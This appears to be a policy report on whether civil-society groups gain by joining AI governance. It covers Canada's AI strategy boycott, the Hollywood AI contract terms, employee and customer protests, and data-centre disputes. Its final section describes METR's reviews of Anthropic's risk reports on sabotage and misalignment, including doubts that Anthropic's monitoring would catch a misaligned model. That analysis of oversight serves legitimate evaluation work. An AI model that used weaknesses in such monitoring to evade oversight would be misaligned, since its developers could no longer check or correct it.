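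Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the group's programs had been running for only two years. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). She also thought the partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. She said the partnership chose case by case where it could have the most impact, and had decided not to take a position on facial recognition.

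Two years is a short trial, so Lyons had a point, but it is hard to credit influence on companies that nobody will name. The partnership had opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial, a business its founding companies did not depend on, but it stayed neutral on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold. Both companies suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020. When Access Now resigned from the partnership four months later, it did not credit the partnership for the suspensions.

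VentureBeat also reported that the partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. This is close to co-optation, because a reader could see Human Rights Watch on the membership list without knowing whether it had supported, opposed or even read a given paper.

Members could still campaign against each other, though. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all belonged to the partnership while they led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition. They gave up little by joining because they continued all their other work. Access Now, a smaller organization, said it wanted to put its efforts where they would have the most impact. The staff time that most seats require is probably a bigger drawback than lost independence.

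### Canada's 30-day consultation

In 2025, Canadian groups went further and refused to take part in a federal process on AI strategy at all. On September 26, the Government of Canada (2025) announced a task force on a new national AI strategy and a month-long public consultation, or "national sprint", in October. Most of the task force came from companies, investors and universities. It also included a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), the head of the First Nations Technology Council and a director of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

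About 40 organizations and more than 100 individuals replied with an open letter published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. They demanded that the government extend the deadline to February 2, 2026, make the task force more representative, and rewrite a survey they considered slanted towards economic benefits. Until then, they would not "participate in and validate" what they saw as a search for public approval of a decision already made.

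Many of the groups' experts had also engaged with the government over the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, despite what they considered a similarly flawed consultation. That bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, leaving Canada without a law and with little trust between the two sides.

The government met almost none of the demands. The public consultation closed on October 31, and the law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the public got no extension, although the task force's own reports didn't appear until early February. The government did add a Black law student to the task force, but that followed a separate letter from Black scholars pointing out that no member was Black.

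Despite the refusal, more than 11,000 people and organizations took part in the consultation. The industry department, ISED, reported on their views without mentioning the controversy and called the exercise the largest public consultation in its history. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports that the department used four AI models to sort 64,600 answers. Michael Geist, a law professor, ran the task force's reports through other models and concluded that the government had presented more agreement than existed. He could check this because the department, to its credit, had published the underlying data.

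Critics who took part fared little better in that summary. Scassa found repeated calls for "meaningful regulation" in the responses, but the department mentioned only "regulatory clarity" and simpler rules in its conclusions, and reported a consensus in favor of certification, audits and AI literacy.

#### The People's Consultation

The refusing groups had promised their own consultation. It opened on January 21, 2026, with guides for people who wanted to hold discussions in their neighborhoods or workplaces, according to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026). The organizers first planned to publish submissions on February 2, then set a submission deadline of March 15 and later extended it to March 23.

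Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reported that the organizers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on March 30. By then the open letter had 275 signatories, according to the organizers' covering email, which Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. The submissions included expert analyses and the results of 12 local discussions, so comparing 65 with 11,000 understates how many people took part and how much thought went into them. But they arrived five months after the government's own consultation closed and only about two months before it published its strategy.

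Some groups refused only partially. OpenMedia, which campaigns on internet policy, signed the letter but also prepared a submission to the sprint, drawing on 3,020 responses from its supporters. CUPE had a researcher on the task force, while one of its locals signed the refusal and its national president publicly supported the People's Consultation. The union's involvement in both processes may have been sensible, but it also made the boycott look less united.

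#### What the groups asked for and what the strategy offered

The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) on June 4. The table compares the strategy with the main substantive demands in the open letter, the organizers' statements at the January launch and the submissions that Future of Good described.

| Demand | What the government promised | Result |
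|---|---|---|
| Strong laws regulating AI | Narrower laws on privacy and online safety | No general AI law |
| Stronger privacy law | A consumer privacy law with a fundamental right to privacy | Promised |
| Action on deepfakes and harmful chatbots | Online safety laws and legal tools against deepfakes | Promised |
| Mandatory transparency | Work on transparency, including marking AI-generated content | Partly promised |
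| Independent audits | A certification program, and $50 million for the national AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models | Partly promised |
| Protection from biased systems | Updated laws and standards, with no details | Promised in general terms |
| Safeguards on AI in policing and national security | Faster testing and use of AI with police and security agencies | Moved the other way |
| A real say for workers | A place for unions in new alliances on skills | No new legal right |
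| Protection from data centers' environmental effects | Clean power and environmental standards, alongside a large building program | Partly promised |
| Indigenous rights over data and AI | Support for Indigenous-led projects and self-determination in how Indigenous communities use AI | Promised in general terms |
| A tax on companies that benefit from AI | Tax incentives for companies that invest | Moved the other way |

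Little of this seems to be the doing of the groups that stayed away, though on paper it is a fairly good result for them. Earlier Liberal governments had already introduced bills on consumer privacy and online harms, which died along with the AI bill when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Respondents to the official consultation had also asked for transparency, oversight and certification. The strategy meets no demand that only the boycotters had made.

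The promises were also vague. Critics called the 50-page strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) told its clients that the government was not considering comprehensive AI legislation for now. Despite the boycott, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, wrote in his introduction that the government had heard from labour and environmental groups, among others, and that the strategy reflected their voices.

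#### What those who took part obtained

Participants whose plans already matched the government's got the best results. The AI company Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force. In its strategy, the government profiles Cohere as a Canadian success and promises to support the growth of domestic AI models and use federal purchasing to help Canadian firms. The same profile includes LawZero, and the government promises to fund or otherwise support research on models built with safety at their core. The investment firm Inovia Capital also had a member on the task force, and the strategy praises a venture fund that the firm launched with a Montreal research institute.

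These results don't prove that the seats changed the government's decisions, since a government that picked "scaling our champions" as a task force theme had presumably already decided to help its champions. Even though its president sat on the task force, the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, said the strategy fell short of a clear and focused plan, according to Baxter (2026), in *Quick Quotes*.

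CUPE's researcher and the head of the First Nations Technology Council gained less. Unions got a place in the planned skills alliances, and Indigenous groups got a promise of support that builds largely on existing programs. The Canadian Labour Congress, the main union federation, welcomed the government's "proactive approach" while repeating its call for stronger laws. Unions that cooperated and civil liberties groups that refused got much the same outcome on regulation.

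In October 2026 the prime minister named a permanent advisory council. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists 13 members, including the Inovia investor and an economist who founded a startup program, both from the task force. LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also a member. The union researcher and the First Nations representative are not on the council. Members can only advise, because ministers remain responsible for decisions.

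That month, AI by All published a new open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asking for seats on this council for civil society, labour and other groups, and for a separate process designed with Indigenous governments. This time the complaint was exclusion. A year earlier it was that the government wanted civil society's participation without its influence, though both complaints can be true of the same government.

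The boycott may have changed how the government consults. The groups had asked for a longer deadline, among other things, and the government's next AI consultation, on transparency, ran for two months instead of one, from July 23 to September 23, 2026, according to ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). This time OpenMedia (2026) took part. But officials may have had more time for a narrower subject, and the extra month fell in the summer holidays.

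### Why one set of seats worked better than the others

Only the AIDS activists clearly changed decisions from inside. Expertise alone doesn't explain their success, though it is the explanation Epstein's account most suggests, and they could hardly have argued about trial design without it. Environmental Defense also had scientists, and the privacy groups in the facial recognition talks had lawyers who knew the subject as well as anyone in the room. These groups knew what to ask for, but their expertise gave the companies no reason to agree.

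Patients had influence because researchers needed volunteers. They could refuse to volunteer without any organization telling them to, so their consent mattered more than an organization's endorsement. DuPont wanted an endorsement but could sell its products without one. The NTIA wanted all sides present but finished its code without full participation. The Canadian government could point to 11,000 responses, so losing a few dozen organizations caused it only some embarrassment among people who follow technology policy.

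It also mattered that the NIH committees' decisions were binding. Once a committee approved a trial's entry rules, those rules governed who could take part. Austria's terms on the Temelín reactor likewise came from talks in which its vote counted. Canada's task force could only recommend. The facial recognition talks, the DuPont framework and the Partnership on AI all produced documents that companies were free to ignore, so even full control of the wording would have brought only modest influence.

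Outside pressure helped the AIDS activists get their seats and continued after they took them. While some members discussed statistics with Fauci, officials knew that others could still organize a demonstration. After the split of 1992, protesters and negotiators continued their work in separate organizations. The seven consumer groups that rejected the facial recognition code in 2016 had no comparable protest movement behind them.

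A less encouraging explanation for the activists' success is that they and the researchers both wanted drugs that worked. They disagreed about how to find them and who should have them in the meantime. Privacy groups and facial recognition companies, by contrast, disagreed about whether the main use of the product was acceptable. A well-run committee can settle disputes over methods and access, but when the parties disagree about the purpose itself, a better committee may make the discussion more polite without resolving it.

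Five disputes are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the AIDS committees had every advantage at once. A panel that improved a rule without a walkout or an angry letter would also be much harder to find, so seats are probably somewhat more useful than these cases suggest.

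## Workers, customers and neighbours confronting AI companies

Patients got votes at the NIH because researchers couldn't run trials without volunteers. AI companies also depend on people who have no vote in their decisions: engineers who build their systems, writers and actors whose work the systems imitate, paying customers, and towns with land and electricity to spare. Since 2018, people in each of these groups have refused to cooperate in some way, and some have bargained instead. Most of the results are only a few years old, and companies have already undone several of them.

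### What the Hollywood strikes won in 2023

In the spring of 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) asked film and television studios for limits on AI. The studios' bargaining group, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, offered an annual meeting about technology instead. According to Fortune (2023), the studios thought it was too early to deal with AI and wanted to wait until 2026. The writers struck on May 2 and reached a tentative agreement on September 24 (Akin Gump, *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck in July and suspended its strike on November 9.

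The writers' main gain concerns pay. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that nothing AI produces can count as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers their fees and credits. Rewriting a script usually pays less than writing one, so without this clause a studio could generate a poor screenplay and pay a writer only to fix it. Because she now counts as the first writer, the studio saves little by generating the draft. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them came from it.

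The actors' contract relies mostly on consent. Before scanning an actor to make a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of her face, body or voice), a producer must normally give 48 hours' notice, describe how the production will use the replica, and get a separate signature. Producers can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required number of people.

Some actors had carried signs calling for a ban. SAG-AFTRA replied in its *FAQs on AI* that it had wanted guardrails, that federal labor law limits the subjects it can insist on bargaining over, and that a ban could backfire because the union can't control companies it has no contract with. It also admitted that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned. A star can probably say no and keep the part, but an actor hired for a day probably can't, so the contract leaves the decision to her when she has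 the least leverage.

In their 2023 strikes, neither the writers' nor the actors' union stopped studios from training AI on work they already owned. The writers reserved the right to argue that such training was illegal, and the studios agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year. The strikes clearly gained a lot compared with the annual meeting the studios had first offered the writers. But the unions were also striking over pay and streaming, so it is hard to say how much of the stoppage was needed to win the AI terms.

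### What the 2026 contracts kept and added

Neither union struck in 2026. Writers approved a new contract on April 24 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). Actors approved theirs on June 4 with 91.42% in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that only about 19% of eligible actors voted and that a walkout never seemed likely.

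The unions kept all the main AI terms they had won in 2023. The table compares the two rounds, using the guild's summary of its contract and, for actors, the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Issue | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written drafts | Can't reduce a writer's pay or credit | Unchanged |
| Licensing past work to train AI | No limit | Written notice to the union and, on request, a discussion that covers pay |
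| Replicas made from existing footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as scanned replicas |
| Replicas that dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replicas the producer didn't make | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them |
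| Replicas during a strike | Allowed where the actor had already consented | Barred where consent is required and the actor could refuse to work |
| Wholly synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with arbitration |

The strike clause may be the most valuable, because it protects the union's ability to refuse. A studio that could finish a film with replicas of striking actors would have a much better fallback. But the clause covers replicas of real people, so the studios' position in the next strike will depend partly on how good synthetic performers are by then.

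The hardest argument was over synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any recognizable actor. An AI "actress" called Tilly Norwood had alarmed many actors, and observers expected the union to propose that any production using such a character pay an actor's wage into a fund. This "Tilly tax" would have worked much like the royalty that musicians won by refusing to record in the 1940s. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that two studio sources considered the idea a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

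The studios instead accepted a process in which a producer who wants a synthetic in a human role must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic adds significant value, even compared with a replica of a real actor. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the wage the producer avoided. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expected this to take about a month and thought the delay and uncertainty would put producers off. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the first arbitrators to rule on it will largely decide how strong the protection is. Under the 2025 dock contract, unresolved disputes over new equipment also go to an arbitrator.

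In 2023 the studios argued that AI was too new to regulate, and in 2026 they made nearly the same argument about training licenses. They cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI as proof that licensing scripts to AI companies wasn't yet a real business, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. The writers settled for notice and a discussion. The actors' version applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the producer for a license to train a publicly available system, so a studio that trains its own model on old films doesn't have to tell the actors.

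In Collingridge's terms, this would have been a good moment to set a price, because the studios had no licensing income to defend. But the writers had a more urgent problem with their health fund, which was in trouble. The contract brought the fund $280 million in new money from the companies, according to WGA. Members accepted higher premiums and a first-year raise of only 1.5% in most minimum rates. The actors' minimum rates rise 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year of the contract that followed the strike (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*).

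Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term, and the actors' union said it agreed only once they made it worthwhile. The extra year preserves terms that the unions might not be able to win again if the studios' alternatives improve, but the unions must also wait until 2030 to fix any clauses that turn out to be weak. The studios later agreed to expanded AI protections for television animation (Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*), and members ratified those contracts in October (Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

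Book authors have done better on training through the courts. In June 2025 a judge ruled that the AI company Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not on pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*). Screenwriters can't easily do the same, because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission. The guild has instead filed briefs supporting other copyright owners, most recently in October 2026 in *The New York Times*' case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

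### A teachers' academy paid for by AI companies

The American Federation of Teachers chose to work with AI companies from the start. In July 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center in New York meant to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million; OpenAI pledged $10 million, partly as technical help; and Anthropic pledged $500,000 for the first year. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, compared the academy to the training centers that building unions run with employers.

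The International Typographical Union similarly taught its members to run the linotype and, later, to use computers, but its contracts reserved those jobs for them. The academy's funders don't employ teachers, and the agreement gives the teachers' union no say over which products school districts buy, whether software grades or monitors teachers, or what happens to jobs. Only the districts and state governments can concede those things.

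The teachers gain free training that they help design, and may avoid worse training directly from the companies. The companies gain customers and an association with a trusted union. Critics complained that the union was adapting teachers to AI instead of organizing them, and the two do compete for staff time and money. It is less clear that the academy has reduced the union's bargaining power, since its locals can still negotiate limits or refuse a product.

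One local had already won a concession through a lawsuit. In 2014 Houston's teachers sued their district over software that rated them by their students' test scores, using a formula the vendor kept secret. The district settled in 2017 and agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of scores they could not challenge, as Pi and colleagues report. The promise was narrow, but it limited what the employer could do with the software, which training could not have done.

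### Google's employees and military contracts

Google's staff quickly won their best-known concession. In 2018, more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew its contract. A week later, it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

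The staff had a lot of leverage because Google was competing hard for AI researchers, who could easily find other jobs, and had told employees that the contract was worth only about $9 million. The Pentagon could continue without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and a colleague argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. That December, Google's Gemini became the first AI model on the Pentagon's new internal AI platform. The employees who had won the pledge had no contract guaranteeing it, so Google could withdraw it without negotiating. By contrast, the dockworkers' container royalty has survived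 since 1960 because it is in a contract that both sides have to renew.

Google's later work for Israel was much harder to stop. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Israeli officials said at the time that the terms prevented the companies from shutting off services because of boycott pressure or denying them to particular parts of the government. Pi and colleagues conclude that the contract made employee protests ineffective. Google fired about 50 people, by the organizers' count, after sit-ins at two of its offices in April 2024.

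The value of Nimbus may have mattered as much as its terms, and Google was also less worried about losing staff in 2024 than in 2018. Microsoft is only a partial comparison because it wasn't part of Nimbus. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft employees had protested for more than a year, and the company had fired some of them. The protests and the reporting together ended one use of its technology, but Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

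People who label data for AI companies are in a weaker position than engineers because the companies buy this work through contractors in several low-wage countries and can easily move it if workers in one country refuse. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that 339 data labelers in Kenya founded the Data Labelers Association in February 2025 to seek better pay and recognition.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

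A campaign called QuitGPT began early in 2026. It objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had made to a political committee supporting Donald Trump, and to US immigration authorities' use of a hiring tool built on OpenAI's technology. It asked people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and tell others to do the same.

The boycott grew suddenly after February 27, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its rival Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon work after insisting on limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Anthropic's app, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Within days the organizers said more than 1.5 million people had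 taken part, but that total included people who had only signed up on the website or shared a post.

Even if all 1.5 million had left, that would have been about one in 600 of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Paying users would have mattered more, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cancelled. The uninstall figures cover a single weekend and don't show who came back.

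OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on March 2 that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that the company was adding language to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI kept the contract, and the amendment did not address the campaign's first two complaints. The change came too fast for lost subscriptions to explain it, which fits King's finding that boycotts work mainly through publicity. Employees at OpenAI and Google had also signed an open letter supporting limits like Anthropic's.

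Leaving was easier in this boycott than in many others, because a dissatisfied customer could switch in minutes to a very similar product from a rival that had just refused the thing she objected to. Switching also rewarded the rival for setting limits. This kind of boycott would be less useful to people who object to chatbots altogether, since most of those who left moved to another one.

Other people withhold data instead of money. Some artists alter their images to corrupt models trained on them, and some web developers trap data-collecting programs in endless mazes of pages. The effect of these tactics on AI's development is unclear, according to Computer Weekly. Blair Attard-Frost, a Canadian AI governance researcher quoted by the publication, considers opting out a challenge to AI governance only when it is part of a wider effort to change who makes the decisions.

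### Data centers and their neighbors

Local governments control zoning, so residents can sometimes block the data centers that AI companies need, which few other opponents of AI can do. According to Data Center Watch, a project run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, local opposition helped block $18 billion of American projects and delay $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. These totals depend on developers' announced budgets, and a project that faces protests may also have lacked power or financing.

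The developer Diode Ventures planned a data center worth about $1.5 billion in Peculiar, Missouri. Pi and colleagues describe how the nondisclosure agreements it required kept elected officials from telling residents the details. Residents organized against the plan, and in October 2024 the city removed data centers from its zoning code. The secrecy probably strengthened the opposition, since people who might have asked for conditions had no details to negotiate over.

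Blocking a project in one place often moves it somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer stayed outside the city limits and arranged a power supply with the local utility. Residents got the developer to drop its plan to cool the buildings with city water, but the council lost the chance to set terms for the rest of the project.

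People who bargained have mostly won terms on electricity bills. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered new data centers in one company's area to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The rule keeps other customers from having to pay for power lines that nobody needs. After the utility introduced it, the demand developers asked to connect fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the plans had been speculative.

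In 2025, Minnesota ended a sales tax exemption on data centers' electricity and made the largest ones pay for a fund that helps low-income households save energy, but it extended their exemption on equipment to 35 years.

Refusals in some towns may have improved the terms offered to others. Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. In January 2026 it promised to pay enough to keep the costs of its American data centers off neighbors' power bills, to replace more water than the centers use, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. In March seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of the power they need. A town negotiating with Microsoft can now start from these promises. But like Google's weapons pledge, they are voluntary, and they will last only if regulators or local governments write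 them into rates, permits and contracts.

### What shaped the outcome of 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues studied what such disputes have in common. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, along with earlier academic studies and news coverage, and found 87 candidate cases. They kept only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or agency, and stopped at 43, when further cases added no new kinds of actor, tactic or outcome. One researcher coded every case, and two others each independently coded half. The coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because one had found evidence that another had missed, and settled these by discussion.

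They identified five factors that affected whether a challenge gained ground:

- whether people could see the harm and trace it to someone
- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted attention
- what it would cost the institution to give in, and whether it had an alternative to the system
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a decision
- how the challengers framed the problem

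The third factor is close to what this report calls a fallback. In 2020, British students protested when an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level exam grades, and the government returned to teachers' assessments within days. Stanford's hospital was just as quick to drop a formula that had left most of its junior doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Both institutions had an easy alternative ready. São Paulo's transit authority, by contrast, had already invested in a facial recognition system, argued that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it, and still had it years later.

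Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another, so even a strong coalition needs a legal mechanism behind it. Some of their own cases suggest this is too strict, since no court made Stanford back down or Google leave Maven. It seems more accurate to say that challengers need enforcement when the institution wants to keep the system and can withstand the criticism.

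Enforcement also takes time. In 2012 disabled people in Idaho sued over a formula that the state used to set their care budgets and called a trade secret. They reframed the case around their right to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 won a settlement that required a new system. In 2025 a judge held the state's health department in contempt for not finishing the work, and it still hadn't finished in 2026. Other gains have shrunk. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition is still in force, but in 2024 voters let police adopt other surveillance tools before seeking approval.

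Pi and colleagues coded 16 of the 43 disputes as ending with someone abandoning the contested system, though two of those were still partly unresolved. Seven of the 14 disputes involving workers or professional groups ended in abandonment, compared with nine of the other 29. This would fit the argument that people whose labor a company needs have more leverage than people it only affects. But the numbers are too small to rely on, and the researchers didn't choose the cases to allow this comparison.

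Six cases produced only symbolic results or none. They include a hunger strike against Anthropic and the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. Both made demands that threatened a company's central business, over harms that mostly hadn't happened yet.

The coding also depends on when it is done. Pi and colleagues record Maven as a dispute that ended within a year, with the system abandoned and a lasting change of policy. Someone coding it after February 2025 could reasonably add that the policy had been dropped. Pi and colleagues warn more generally that victories can be partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to plan for a separate enforcement stage.

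### Why organizations drop AI systems

Pi and colleagues started from protests, so they couldn't say how often protest is the reason a system is abandoned. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied abandoned systems instead. They searched the 2,109 entries in another public repository of AI incidents for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and found 143 cases. They removed 52 that didn't involve AI or in which the organization had only changed the system or brought it back, which left 91 systems abandoned between 2016 and 2025.

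Organizations had dropped 77 of the 91 (85%) after putting them into use. Ethical concerns such as bias or privacy contributed to 81 decisions, and legal or regulatory concerns to about 38. Stakeholder feedback, as Chappidi and Singh call it, contributed to about half (the paper gives the count as both 48 and 45). This category includes backlash on social media, criticism from rights groups and investigative journalism, so organized refusal accounts for only some of these cases. The causes also overlap, since a newspaper investigation may reveal bias, provoke a protest and bring in a regulator.

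Chappidi and Singh then got a very different picture when they surveyed people who build AI systems about projects their organizations had dropped. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that respondents thought their organizations should have abandoned. Technical problems, such as missing data or poor results, played a part in 14 of these 17 cases. Money or staff shortages played a part in nine, as did internal priorities, while ethical concerns played a part in three and legal ones in one. Stakeholder feedback played a part in eight, but in this survey that could mean a client who didn't want the product.

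| Reason | Repository (91 abandoned systems) | Survey (17 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 89% | 18% |
| Stakeholder feedback | 49–53% | 47% |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 41–42% | 6% |
| Technical problems | 25–29% | 82% |
| Cost or lack of resources | 4% | 53% |

The survey is very small, and its respondents volunteered through professional networks. But the difference makes sense if outsiders mostly learn about AI systems once they are in use, while companies quietly drop many others that don't work or cost too much. Public pressure is therefore probably a common reason for withdrawing controversial systems already in use, but a much rarer reason for dropping AI projects in general.

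Even when a project's withdrawal is well documented, the reason for it can be hard to establish. Stanford researchers took down a public demo of their language model Alpaca in 2023 after critics pointed out that it produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned the cost of running it. In Toronto, residents fought for more than two years against a data-driven district planned by Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, which abandoned the project in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The opposition had delayed the project until the pandemic arrived, so both may have contributed to its end.

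Organizations also revive systems they have abandoned. Uber stopped its self-driving tests in Tempe, Arizona, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, then resumed testing in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents said their organizations would probably return to a dropped project once they had more time or staff.

Both studies rely on publicized cases, and they share an author, Jatinder Singh, so they aren't fully independent. Neither includes companies that cancel a plan because their engineers complained in a meeting, which makes pressure look weaker than it is, or towns that ask for better terms and get nothing, which makes it look stronger. Fewer than one in 20 entries in the repository that Chappidi and Singh used recorded an abandoned system, which suggests that most AI systems that cause public controversy stay in use.

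## What this means for groups deciding whether to join frontier AI governance

Most civil-society bodies can't build a frontier AI model, switch one off or go on strike against its makers. When a company or government invites a union, rights group or charity to help govern the technology, the group can offer its endorsement and expertise. It can also mobilize the public, sue or lobby legislators, with or without an invitation. How much it gains by joining depends mostly on which of these matter most to the company or government.

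### What companies and governments need

AI companies can usually manage without endorsements. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and presumably few of them chose ChatGPT because a charity approved of it. Rival developers and government customers make it even harder to bargain with one company at a time. When Anthropic insisted on limits to military use early in 2026, the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. A government that can replace a leading AI company that quickly can easily replace a charity that leaves a panel.

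Only a few organizations outside the AI companies have the technical expertise to judge whether a model might evade its developers' control, and a company that has publicly promised outside checks needs one of them. Knowing how AI affects tenants, patients or prisoners is just as useful for writing good rules, but a company can release a model without that knowledge.

Critics can influence a company through lawsuits and regulators even if the company wants nothing from them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. A coalition of California nonprofits, most with no expertise in AI, pressed their state's attorney general to step in. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. In October the two attorneys general allowed a revised plan on conditions, including that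 the committee that can halt a model's release stay under the nonprofit. The coalition had wanted more, and it shares the credit with former employees and Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

National governments want the investment and military advantage that AI companies promise, so a boycott by rights groups does them little harm, as the Canadian groups found. Looking closed would harm the United Nations more, because it has no AI industry of its own and its member states resolved to hold "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" on AI.

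### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's published reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and non-public evidence, and both organizations revised their documents as a result. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a report on one model and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one (METR 2026).

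The reviews then became more critical. METR's evaluators wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version, and METR's evaluators called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review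 or blacked out any part of it but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method but kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. If METR is right, the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

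Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff got equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

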